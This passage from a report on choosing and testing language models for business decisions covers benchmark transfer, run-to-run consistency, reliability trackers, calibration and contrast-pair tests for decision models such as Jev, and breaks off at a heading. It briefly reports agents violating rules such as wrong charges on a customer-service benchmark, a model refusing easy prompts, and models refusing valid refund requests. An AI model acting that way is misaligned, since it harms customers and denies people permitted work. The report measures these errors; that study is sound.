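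The trend also depended on how researchers ran the test. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, showed a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another that offered fewer answer choices and differed in other details. BoolQ, the yes/no test, seemed to show no trend in a study whose models all had similar losses, but the trend became clearer with a wider range of models, as the calculation for close candidates would suggest.

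Lourie and colleagues used data from only two research projects, one of which had no model above 1 billion parameters. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) in which loss corresponded closely to capability across model sizes and designs, as long as the training data stayed the same. This is useful to a developer planning its next model, but a buyer compares models from different companies that trained on different data. Lourie and colleagues also found that changing the text used to measure loss can reverse which training data appears better.

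### Choosing the best model for each question

If models have different strengths, a system that sends each question to the right model should beat the best single model. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimated the gain in *The Capability Frontier* by running each of 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks. The best single model on each benchmark was right 82.4% of the time on average. Picking the model with the best record on each question raised this to 89.4%.

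Part of that gain is selection bias. If each of 21 models answers a question correctly half the time, the luckiest will be right about eight times in ten attempts. A researcher who picks that model will expect 80% accuracy but get 50%. Fowler and colleagues corrected for this bias and arrived at 88.8%. It therefore accounted for only 0.6 of the 7.0 points on average, though it reached 4.5 points on one programming benchmark. The bias is small overall because models get many questions consistently right or consistently wrong, which leaves little room for luck.

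The corrected gain of 6.4 points is evidence that models of different general ability answer different questions correctly. But it is an upper limit, because no software can identify in advance which model will answer a particular question best. The claim in the study's title that benchmarks miss "82% of model performance" assumes even more. The figure comes from a system that gets ten answers from every model and has a free, perfect judge to pick a correct one, and a shop with such a judge could decide refunds without the models.

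Fowler and colleagues also measured consistency. A model scored 100% if it was always right or always wrong on each question, and 0% if it was right half the time on every question. Scores ranged from 76% for GLM-4.6 to 90% for GPT-5-mini, and they found no significant link between consistency and either quality or cost. However, their published averages give a correlation of about 0.4 between consistency and quality. With so few models, that is borderline statistically significant, so a moderate link remains possible.

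### What would settle the question

Nearly all this evidence concerns public benchmarks, which developers can see and train for. A better test would use private tasks from many companies, with answers that staff have checked. Researchers would choose models of similar age and price. Before running the models, they would publish a forecast, based only on general scores, of which model would do best on each task and by how much.

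Existing studies use parts of this design. Zhu fixed hypotheses in advance but tested them on a public leaderboard. Amin published dated forecasts, and five later models fell within the predicted range, but the range extended 16 points in either direction, so the forecasts were unlikely to be wrong. Patel and colleagues have proposed a pilot study and stated which results would prove them wrong, including a correlation of 0.85 or more between rankings on familiar and new cases for at least two of three kinds of new case.

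Testing whether one model is better than another on average requires many tasks. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) reports results for 13 model configurations on 16 private science tasks. Twelve configurations did better than random guessing, but no two of them differed detectably. If one model led by an average of 3 points with a spread of 6, researchers would need about 63 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

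It would be most useful for buyers to know how many extra errors a company makes if it buys the model that benchmark scores predict will do best, instead of the one that does best on its own cases. Researchers would have to pick the best model on one half of the cases and score it on the other half, or selection bias would make testing look more valuable than it is. The refund shop recovers the cost of its own test in a month if the test cuts wrong approvals by half a percentage point. If the predicted model were usually within half a point of the best one, a shop of this size would have little reason to run its own test.

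## Whether stronger models give the same answer every time

Run-to-run consistency is how often a model gives the same result when it receives the same case again. For example, if the refund component denies a request, then approves it when the customer sends the same message an hour later, one of the two decisions was wrong.

A stronger model can be more accurate without being more consistent, though a buyer might expect both. A model that is always right gives the same answer every time, but below 100% accuracy either measure can improve without the other.

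### Why identical requests can get different answers

Chatbots are designed to vary their replies. The software picks each token at random, favouring the more probable ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same request should produce the same reply.

In practice, a model sometimes gives different answers to the same input, and one cause is rounding. A large language model does billions of additions for every token. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, if a computer that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds up to 101.

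The order can change from run to run because a shared server processes many users' requests together in batches. The batch size can affect how the chip divides up the sums, so the probabilities for the shop's request may shift slightly when other users send more messages. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists rounding, batch size and the changing order in which chips schedule their work as reasons output still varies at a temperature of zero.

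Rounding differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied. They can then change which token the software picks, and every later token builds on that choice. A component that reads the probability of "approve" once is at risk only when a request falls very close to a threshold, while a model that writes a thousand words of reasoning first can diverge at any of more than a thousand tokens. Many reasoning models also don't let users set the temperature, so some randomness in choosing tokens remains. An organization that runs an open-weight model on its own machine can process requests one at a time, which removes the effect of other users' requests but wastes much of the machine's capacity.

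### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers use two measures of repeated success. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^*k* = *p*ᵏ

The probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is a suitable measure when someone can check the attempts and keep a good one, as with the server scripts in the study by Hassan and colleagues. For refunds, the suitable measure is the probability that all *k* attempts succeed, because every decision takes effect.

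Small error rates compound over a series of decisions. If an agent has to make 20 independent decisions to settle a complicated return and gets each one right 97% of the time, it gets all 20 right in about 54% of cases (0.97²⁰). To get all 20 right in 95% of cases, it would need to be right about 99.7% of the time on each decision.

Running one request 20 times can give very different results from making 20 separate decisions, and a component's accuracy doesn't show how different. For example, two refund components could both be 97% accurate and make about 300 errors a month. The first has a 97% chance of deciding any given request correctly each time it runs, while the second is always right on 97% of requests and always wrong on the remaining 3%. If the shop submitted every request 20 times, the first component would get all 20 runs right on 54% of requests and the second on 97%.

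To estimate these measures, researchers run each case *n* times and count the correct results, *c*. With C(*n*, *k*) as the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*, the estimates are

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

If a request succeeds in five of six runs, there are 15 ways to choose four of the runs, and five of those contain only successes. The estimate of pass^4, the chance that all four runs succeed, is therefore 5/15, or 33%, while the estimate of pass@4, the chance that at least one succeeds, is 100%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, but with so few runs that method overestimates pass^4 on average.

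### Accuracy and reliability over two years

Most of Rabanser and colleagues' earlier findings covered 18 months of model releases, and they have since extended their study to 24 months. They divide reliability into four dimensions taken from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when nothing has changed. Robustness is whether it still works after a harmless change, such as a reworded instruction or a failed connection. Predictability is whether its confidence matches its results, and safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does.

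The study covers 15 models, from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026), so it leaves out the strongest current ones. The researchers tested them on 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark, which require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. They also used 26 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and pays refunds. They excluded the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them. Each model attempted every task five times, at a temperature of zero where the provider allowed it. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, made tools fail or changed the format of the data.

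Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the current scores. Average accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability, on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

That comparison makes progress look smaller than it was. The overall score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and even the least accurate agent scores 0.92 for robustness, so stronger agents have little room to improve on it. The agent with the highest overall score beats the least accurate one by 0.02 on robustness, 0.10 on consistency and 0.41 on predictability. The consistency score also reflects whether an agent takes the same steps in the same order and uses a similar amount of computing each time, which may matter to an auditor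 but not to a customer waiting for a refund.

Stronger models did clearly better at following rules. On τ-bench, the newest models had the fewest violations overall, though wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google's models shows at least one violation in 14% of verified tasks for Gemini 2.5 Flash and in 6% for the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. A language model identified the violations, so some judgments may be wrong.

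Rewording an instruction still caused errors, mainly on GAIA. When the researchers rephrased its questions with typos and abbreviations typical of ordinary users, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 69% of its original accuracy and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 88%.

### A consistency score that rewards constant failure

Outcome consistency, the part of the consistency score most relevant to the shop, compares only whether runs succeed or fail. If *p̂* is the share of a task's five runs that succeed, the task scores (2*p̂* − 1)², and the researchers average this over all tasks. A task's score equals 1 minus twice the probability that, of two runs with success rate *p̂*, one succeeds and the other fails.

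An earlier version of the study used a faulty formula, which the researchers corrected after four readers noticed the mistake. The formula divided the estimated variance of the runs by *p̂*(1 − *p̂*), the largest variance possible at success rate *p̂*, and subtracted the result from 1. But the usual estimate of variance from *K* runs is *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) × *K*/(*K* − 1), so with five runs the division gave 1.25 whenever the runs disagreed at all. The software then replaced the resulting score of −0.25 with 0.

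| Successful runs out of five | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The original score was the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. The corrected score distinguishes between one run differing from the others and an even split, but a task that the agent fails every time still scores 1. Rabanser and colleagues want to measure consistency separately from accuracy, and argue that an agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably.

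As a result, a very weak agent can get a high score. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 16.7% of the time and scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while GPT-5.5 succeeds 71.1% of the time and scores 0.71.

This is partly arithmetic, because an agent with accuracy *a* cannot have an average outcome consistency below (2*a* − 1)². That minimum is 0.44 at 16.7% accuracy, 0 at 50% and 0.18 at 71.1%, so agents that succeed about half the time have the most room to be inconsistent. The lowest outcome consistency on the tracker, 0.55, does belong to an agent with 50.3% accuracy. If an agent were always as inconsistent as its accuracy allowed, its score would still rise from 0 to 0.36 as its accuracy rose from 50% to 80%.

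The score also misses some inconsistent answers. Suppose the refund component wrongly denies a valid request on Monday and wrongly escalates it on Tuesday. Both results are failures, so the request scores 1 even though the two answers differ.

### Whether smaller models are more consistent

Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways, but they did not test this explanation. A weaker model may also score well on consistency because it fails more tasks on every attempt.

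Google's models fit the pattern. On the verified τ-bench tasks, the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 0.73 for outcome consistency and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0.66, though Pro is more accurate (71.8% against 59.0%). On GAIA, both score 0.73. The τ-bench gap is small for a test with 26 tasks, since it would have disappeared if Pro had succeeded once more on each of three tasks it solved in four of five runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash is also more consistent than Gemini 3.1 Pro, by 0.86 to 0.79 on τ-bench and 0.84 to 0.83 on GAIA, but it is three months newer.

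Strong models do better on other figures on the tracker. The four most accurate agents have the four highest scores for outcome consistency, from 0.81 to 0.87. The least accurate agent has the fifth-highest, which suggests that agents can score high by nearly always succeeding or nearly always failing. Fowler and colleagues found no significant link between consistency and quality, and their measure also gave constant failure a perfect score.

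The task may matter more than the model. In Princeton's *Agent*, GPT-5.5 has an overall consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other. That gap is wider than the one between the most and least consistent of the 15 agents when each agent's scores are averaged across the two benchmarks. The shop would therefore learn little about a model's consistency on refunds from its score on web research.

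### Sixteen attempts at easy questions

Easy questions show consistency more clearly, because a model can't do well by failing all of them. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) assembled 136 families of four prompts each for *Humanity's First Exam* and published 28 of the families. The prompts in a family test the same skill with small changes, such as different names or a different layout, and the correct answers may differ. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

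The Google researchers ran 18 models without tools, six times on every prompt. From these runs they estimated how often a model would succeed in all 16 attempts if it tried each of the four prompts four times. The table shows seven of the models at the highest reasoning setting in the study.

| Model | Single attempt | At least one of four attempts at a prompt | All four attempts at a prompt | All 16 attempts at a family |
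|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% (±4.3) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% (±5.8) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% (±6.4) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7% | 94.5% | 89.2% | 67.6% (±7.7) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% (±7.6) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% (±6.7) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% (±6.0) |

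GPT-6.2 Astra was the best of the 18 models and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite the weakest. Even Flash-Lite would succeed at least once in 16 attempts in 98.8% of families, so it rarely lacked the ability altogether. Requiring success every time also widens the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind Astra on single attempts but 29.4 points behind on whole families.

If every attempt succeeded independently with the same probability, Astra would get all 16 right in 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, of families, and Flash-Lite in about 0.2%. Both actually do much better because their errors cluster on particular prompts.

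On easy questions, Astra, the strongest model, is also far more consistent than Flash-Lite. Astra succeeds at least once in four attempts on 97.9% of prompts and every time on 97.5%, so on almost every prompt it is either always right or always wrong. For Flash-Lite, the same two figures are 31 percentage points apart. Running Astra three times and taking the majority answer would correct almost none of its errors, because it would usually repeat them. Majority voting can help more with a weaker model, provided that the model is right more often than wrong on the request in question.

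Kelly and colleagues found that a model's failure on one prompt only weakly predicted failure on the others in its family. Among the 12 best models, 61–85% of the families with any error had errors on just one of the four prompts. A component that reliably handles a refund for a kettle might therefore fail on a nearly identical request about a toaster.

### What the selection of prompts did to the scores

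These percentages do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept a prompt only if at least one model on a test panel had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. When they later cut each family from five prompts to four, they usually removed the easiest variant unless a reviewer had found a problem with another. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the collection was complete, so the researchers did not choose the prompts to defeat those models specifically, but they did choose prompts that similar models had got wrong.

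The selection may also have affected the ranking. Of the seven models on the panel, three came from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Since models from the same developer tend to share errors, the collection probably contains more prompts that are hard for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's. This could account for part of OpenAI's lead.

People also get some of these "easy" prompts wrong. Without calculators or other tools, they answered 90.8% of the original prompts in the final families correctly, even after the researchers removed prompts that fewer than three of four people solved. Astra scored higher, with 97.8% on single attempts, but its figure includes the variants. Nobody has measured how often a person would get all 16 attempts right.

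The refund component would probably avoid the most common errors, because misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and 58% of the prompts include an image. On families without images, the nine best models got all 16 attempts right 83–97% of the time. Some of the remaining errors could easily occur with refunds. In 8% of wrong attempts, the model answered a familiar version of the question and overlooked the changed detail, much as it might apply a 30-day return limit where the shop allows 14. Small models sometimes worked out the right result and then wrote down a different one, which in a refund component would mean paying the wrong amount despite sound reasoning.

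### Cheaper models and shorter reasoning

Within each developer's range, the more expensive models generally did better, with two exceptions. Gemini 4 Neon, a mid-priced model, got all 16 attempts right in 85.8% of families, compared with 80.5% for Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6% and the higher-ranked Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0%.

The error margins overlap in both cases. Neon's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 80.0% to 91.6%, and Carbon's from 74.1% to 86.9%. The study therefore shows no visible benefit from the more expensive model, but it does not establish that the cheaper one is better. Kelly and colleagues attribute Opus's result largely to refusals. Opus refused to answer in 1.6% of attempts, and a single refusal fails a whole family. If refusals, cut-off replies and technical errors counted as correct, Opus would rise to 67.4% and Sonnet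 to 70.0%, which would close a little under half of the gap.

The amount of reasoning often made more difference than the choice between neighbouring models. Providers let customers set how much a model reasons before it answers, and a shop might choose a low setting to save time and money. At the low setting, Sonnet's score for whole families fell from 67.6% to 35.3% and Astra's from 92.4% to 74.3%, while Neon's stayed about the same, at 86.8%. A buyer who chose Astra for its top score but ran it at the low setting would have done better with Neon. However, Neon reasoned much more than Astra at that setting, using an average of 787 tokens to Astra's 14 by the providers' own counts, which are not strictly comparable.

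Extra reasoning helped most with rules and calculations. Gemini 4 Carbon's score on mathematical and rule-following task families rose from 55.1% at low effort to 97.5% at high effort, but its score on visual ones rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Checking a return date against a policy is more like the mathematical and rule-following tasks. Switching reasoning off altogether lowered scores the most. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 44.7% at high effort, 36.6% at low effort and 8.0% with no reasoning, so low effort was enough for most of the improvement.

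### When a stable answer is wrong

A model can give the same wrong answer every time. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of genes from lung cancer patients. For each gene, the table listed the difference in activity between two kinds of tissue and an adjusted p-value, which is lower when the difference is less likely to be a false alarm. Each model did each task ten times at a temperature of zero.

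One task was to list every gene with an adjusted p-value above 0.05 and no higher than 0.10, which a spreadsheet can do. There were 35 such genes. In such tasks the models typically returned the same list every time, but none found the right one. Riasat scored each list by dividing the number of genes it shared with the correct list by the number that appeared in either. GPT-5.2 scored 0.47, Gemini 0.28 and Claude 0. Gemini's list contained all 35 correct genes along with many others. A model that listed all 127 genes with values up to 0.15 would get the same score as Gemini.

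In another task, the models chose the 20 most promising of those 127 genes. Each model made the same choices every time. Gemini's 20 matched the reference list exactly, while GPT-5.2's included five genes from the list and Claude's included none. These mismatches are weaker evidence of error than they seem, because the reference list ranks genes by p-value alone, while the prompt told the models to consider the size of the difference as well. GPT-5.2 may therefore have followed the instructions reasonably. The filtering task is the better example because it has only one correct answer.

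When Riasat asked for a ranked list, Claude also returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table. A failure this uniform might come from the model or from a fault in the set-up that kept it from reading the table properly, and ten identical runs are not enough to tell which. The study used one dataset and three models, so it shows that stable errors happen but not how common they are.

The shop could easily make the same mistake. If its component wrongly approves a late return ten times out of ten, it scores perfectly on a consistency test, and a customer who asks twice gets the same wrong answer. Staff can find the error only by comparing the component's answer with one they have checked. Astra's results suggest that this problem matters more as models improve, because most of its remaining errors were ones it repeated.

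Stable errors are at least easier to fix once someone finds them. Staff who discover that the component ignores the 14-day limit can add a date check in code, but errors that come and go give them no such pattern to correct. The shop can also save its first decision and return it whenever the same request comes in, so that customers gain nothing by asking again. This works with any model, but a wrongly refused customer will keep getting the same refusal until a person reviews the case.

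## Models built only to decide, and whether their confidence can be trusted

An error that a model makes every time does less harm if the model also reports low confidence, because the software can then send the case to a person. Decision models, which answer with probabilities instead of text, are meant to make this easy.

### Jev and the open models that followed

TypeSafe released Jev, the best-known decision model, on 15 September 2026. A request to Jev contains a text or data record and one or more questions about it. The answer to each question is one of up to 255 options, a level on a scale, or the probability that a statement is true. The shop could ask in one request whether a kettle is faulty, whether the customer has used it, and whether to approve, deny or escalate. Jev answers each question independently, so its answers can contradict one another.

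TypeSafe charges $0.042 per million input tokens. The requests that Deußer and colleagues sent averaged 630 tokens, and at that length the shop's 10,000 monthly requests would cost about 26 cents a month. TypeSafe has not published Jev's size, design or training data.

Other developers soon released open-weight alternatives. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) lists more than 20. Most are ordinary models, usually from Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma families, that have been trained further on decisions. Some just read the probabilities an ordinary model assigns to each option.

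### Jev against two ordinary models

Deußer and colleagues sent the same 346,009 requests, drawn from 37 public datasets, to Jev, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B. Jev did better than Qwen on 27 datasets, worse on nine and equally well on one. The two models' error margins did not overlap on 11 of the datasets where Jev led, but they overlapped on all nine where Qwen led. Jev beat the much smaller Gemma model on all 37.

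Jev and Qwen both classified 96.5% of film reviews correctly. Jev's largest lead in accuracy was 15 points, on WinoGrande, a commonsense test in which the model chooses between two words to fill a gap in a sentence.

Part of Jev's lead on older tests may come from test questions that were in its training data. On MMLU, Jev answered 94.3% of questions in calculation-heavy subjects correctly and 91.3% in the others. Both ordinary models scored lower in the calculation-heavy subjects, as one would expect of models that answer without writing out their working. TypeSafe itself lists arithmetic among Jev's weaknesses. Deußer and colleagues consider training on the questions the most plausible explanation, though nobody can confirm it without Jev's training data.

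Jev lost its advantage in two text games where each decision affects the next. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, a model picks one command at a time. Jev completed 35.1% of 134 games and Qwen completed 54.5%. In TextWorld, which includes searching rooms and cooking from a recipe, Jev completed 42.2% of 90 games and Qwen completed 51.1%, though the error margins for TextWorld overlap.

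In ALFWorld, 44.7% of Jev's steps repeated one of the two previous steps with the same result, compared with 27.2% of Qwen's, even though every request included the full history of the game. Jev did better at blackjack, where the best move follows from the visible cards. It chose that move 90.0% of the time, compared with 84.9% for Qwen.

In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in simulated customer service. An agent completed 77.6% of its tasks when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did everything, but only 66.1% when Jev chose each action and DeepSeek filled in the details. Using Jev cut the median task time from 267 seconds to 161, but the slowest tasks took longer because wrong choices led to repeated lookups and retries. The shop could therefore let Jev make a single refund decision while ordinary code keeps track of the steps already taken.

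### What the output format contributes

Comparing Jev with another model cannot show whether the decision format itself helps, because the models differ in many other ways. A fair test would use the same underlying model with and without that format. Tang and Zheng found that 21 of the 27 early papers that evaluated a model did not compare its results with option probabilities from an ordinary model.

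Five papers tested whether the decision format itself improves accuracy, and none showed a clear gain. In one, the same model scored 76.1% with a dedicated decision output and with its normal output. Tang and Zheng found that many reports of Jev matching stronger models came from tests that nearly every strong model passed. On JudgeBench, a harder test of judging answers, Jev trailed GPT-6 Astra by 14.6 points. All these papers appeared within nine days of Jev's release.

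Geuter and colleagues later took Gemma 4 31B, an ordinary open-weight model, and read the probabilities of the answer letters. The model was badly overconfident, so they rescaled its probabilities. The method divides the scores behind the probabilities by a constant, which researchers choose on separate cases. For a yes/no question, a raw probability *p* becomes

*p*′ = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^(1/*T*))

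where *T* is the constant. For Gemma's yes/no answers *T* was 7.2, which turns a probability of 99% into 65%. The more probable answer always stays the same, so rescaling changes the confidence without changing the decision at a threshold of 0.5.

Their test has 2,352 questions and weights accuracy and calibration equally. Rescaling raised Gemma's score from 72.9 to 79.6, compared with 80.1 for Jev. On accuracy alone, corrected for guessing, both scored 71.9. The researchers built this test themselves, but the two models were also nearly level on seven public datasets, where Gemma averaged 88.4% and Jev 88.0%. A smaller ordinary model, Qwen3.5-4B, averaged 76.8%.

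Further training raised Gemma's score to 89.0. In a separate experiment with an earlier version of the training method, training only the part that produces the decision did not improve the score. Training the rest of the model and leaving that part unchanged raised it to 84.9. This supports the audit's conclusion that accuracy comes mainly from the model and its training. Jev's one remaining advantage was on six tests that rely mostly on general knowledge, where it averaged 92.9%, compared with 89.5% for the trained Gemma.

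### Pairs of cases that differ in one detail

*DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built around contrast pairs, which are two nearly identical cases whose correct answers differ because one decisive detail has changed. In one pair, a shopper wants a product whose price and shipping fee add up to less than 500.84 Swedish kronor. The product costs 476.80 kronor and meets all the other conditions. The correct answer is yes when shipping is 24.03 kronor, which makes the total 500.83, but no when shipping is 24.05, which makes it 500.85.

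| Model | Probability of "yes" when the fee is 24.03 | Probability of "yes" when the fee is 24.05 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, at its lowest reasoning setting | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| StartLux-27B Instant | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Perplexity Decider | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Clef 27B | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Perplexity Decider gave the valid product a slightly higher probability, but at a threshold of 0.5 it would accept both products. Clef would reject both. Each model gets one of the two cases right and so scores 50% on ordinary accuracy, although it has missed the detail that matters. Zhuang and colleagues therefore count a pair as correct only if the model gets both cases right.

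The benchmark has 7,800 cases of this kind in 13 groups of tasks, such as checking a booking for conflicts or deciding whether a user may open a folder. Some sets contain three or more related cases, and the model must get all of them right. A program generated the cases and computed their answers, which separately written programs confirmed. The benchmark also includes 32,233 questions from 35 public tests.

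In October 2026, Zhuang and colleagues tested 40 decision models on it. Random guessing would solve 16.1% of the sets, and 19 of the 40 models did worse. A model that overlooks the changed detail gives the same answer to both cases and fails the pair, while random guessing gets a quarter of yes/no pairs right. Some models also lost points because they could not take in long inputs.

The researchers themselves developed the two top-ranked models, StartLux-27B Instant and StartLux-27B AutoThink. The Instant model also performed strongly on an independent test by Geuter and colleagues, scoring 88.5, well ahead of Jev and almost level with that group's best model. The size of its lead on its developers' own benchmark still deserves some caution.

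### Models of the same size

Eight of the decision models have 27 billion parameters and answer in a single pass, without writing out any reasoning. They solved between 24.9% and 75.4% of the sets. The table also includes Jev and the ordinary Qwen3.8-27B for comparison. On the public tests, a score of 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Model | Developer | Sets solved | Score on public tests |
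|---|---|---|---|
| StartLux-27B Instant | StartLux | 75.4% | 59.4 |
| Decision 3.0 d3 | vLLM Semantic Router | 71.3% | 56.7 |
| Perplexity Decider | Perplexity | 70.1% | 57.0 |
| Decision 2.0 Vega | vLLM Semantic Router | 51.4% | 55.5 |
| Kev 27B | Jared Palmer | 44.2% | 54.0 |
| JEV-27B | AutoTrust AI Lab | 44.2% | 54.4 |
| Jebadiah 27B | Frontier Infra | 43.3% | 55.3 |
| Clef 27B | Cloudflare | 24.9% | 52.4 |
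| Jev (size unpublished) | TypeSafe | 31.0% | 55.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, ordinary model | Alibaba | 12.9% | 51.6 |

JEV-27B is a separate model from TypeSafe's Jev, although its developers trained it partly on Jev's answers. According to Geuter and colleagues, StartLux-27B Instant and Clef 27B both started as Qwen3.8-27B. Since they share a size and starting point, their further training is the most likely cause of the 50-point gap between them.

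Some of that training may have resembled the benchmark. Perplexity's published list of training tasks includes arithmetic, looking up values in tables and deciding whether a policy applies. A company whose cases are quite different might see a smaller gap between the models.

One group of tasks closely resembles the refund shop's. The model reads a policy of 4 to 12 rules with exceptions and must approve, deny or escalate each case. Most sets consist of three cases under the same policy, one for each answer. StartLux-27B Instant solved all the sets, Perplexity Decider 97.5%, Kev 44.3% and Clef 27.9%. Good results here did not carry over to every other task, as Perplexity Decider solved only 33.8% of the sets that involved putting waiting cases in order of priority.

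The single-pass models were especially bad at sums. The four with detailed results each solved at most 5% of the pairs that depended on a total price, as in the shipping example. StartLux-27B AutoThink, which reasons in writing when its first answer has a probability below 0.9, solved 57%. A few lines of ordinary code would solve all of these pairs if the prices were supplied as separate numbers.

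### Larger and smaller models of one family

Within the Decision families, each larger model solved more sets, so there was no inverse scaling.

| Parameters | Decision 2.0 | Decision 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| 0.8 billion | 4.4% | 7.4% |
| 2 billion | 6.2% | 11.7% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 38.0% |
| 9 billion | 19.6% | 43.3% |
| 27 billion | 51.4% | 71.3% |

Size may not account for the whole increase, because the 27-billion-parameter models build on Qwen3.8, while most of the smaller ones build on the older Qwen3.5. Duan and colleagues found a similar rise on their own benchmark, where Kev's accuracy went from 49.6% at 0.8 billion parameters to 68.9% at 4 billion, 70.9% at 9 billion and 77.2% at 27 billion.

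Size was a much weaker guide when comparing models from different developers. The Decision 3.0 model with 4 billion parameters solved 38.0% of the sets, while Clef 27B solved 24.9%. On the public tests, Clef was slightly ahead, by 52.4 to 51.3. A buyer who went by size or public scores would have picked Clef, which more often overlooks a decisive detail.

Perplexity Decider and JEV-27B are another such pair, 2.6 points apart on the public tests but 26 points apart on the controlled sets. Public scores were still informative, since the two rankings had a correlation of 0.88 across eight selected models. The generated cases also differ from the public questions in subject, so the scoring method does not explain the whole difference.

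### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

In most of the generated tasks, some cases contain a deliberate problem, such as a missed deadline, and others contain none. Kev and JEV-27B are both about 70% accurate overall, but Zhuang and colleagues found that Kev correctly handled 56.5% of the problem-free cases and 77.5% of those with a problem, compared with 63.0% and 71.9% for JEV-27B.

Suppose the shop's models had these error rates, with valid requests as the problem-free cases. If a wrong refusal costs €10 and a wrong approval costs €40, the monthly errors would be as follows.

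| Model | Valid requests refused | Invalid requests approved | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 1,528 | 382 | €30,560 |
| JEV-27B | 2,960 | 562 | €52,080 |
| Kev 27B | 3,480 | 450 | €52,800 |
| Clef 27B | 5,384 | 466 | €72,480 |

Kev and JEV-27B would cost the shop almost the same, but Kev would refuse about 520 more customers entitled to a refund. Clef would approve about as many invalid requests as Kev but refuse 1,900 more valid ones. Real requests would produce far fewer errors, because many of the benchmark cases fall just inside or just outside a limit. The balance between the two kinds of error could also change with the task.

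Changing the threshold did little to correct such an imbalance. On yes/no pairs, Clef gave the valid case the higher probability 78.6% of the time but got both cases right in only 25.0% of pairs. Zhuang and colleagues chose the single threshold that worked best on these same pairs, which raised the share with both cases right to only 30.6%. For Perplexity Decider, the best threshold raised that share from 74.1% to 74.2%. No single threshold can separate the cases in both pairs if one pair gets probabilities of 0.86 and 0.84 and the other gets two values near 0.1.

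### Answers that change while the score stays the same

Zhuang and colleagues also used a language model to rewrite many of the cases as emails, support tickets or memos, and checked that every fact was still there. Nimble, a decision model with 9 billion parameters, changed 20.7% of its answers when given the rewritten cases. The share of sets it solved fell by only 0.2 percentage points, because almost as many sets became right as became wrong. Kev 27B changed 13.9% of its answers, and its share also fell by 0.2 points. At Kev's rate, about 1,390 of the shop's customers a month would get a different decision if they presented the same facts in another form.

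The stronger models changed fewer of their answers, with StartLux-27B Instant changing 5.8% and Perplexity Decider 6.4%. The researchers ran this experiment on an earlier version of the cases, before they corrected faults in some of them.

Medical questions show the same pattern. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, tested 23 models on 8,742 cases from 15 datasets. They renamed the options, changed their order, or asked about each option separately. None of this moved Jev's average accuracy by more than half a percentage point, yet each version of Jev changed about 6% of its answers on average. The 27-billion-parameter Decision 3.0 model changed 4.7%. Baichuan-M3, an ordinary medical model, changed 19.0% despite its 235 billion parameters.

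### Good calibration on average

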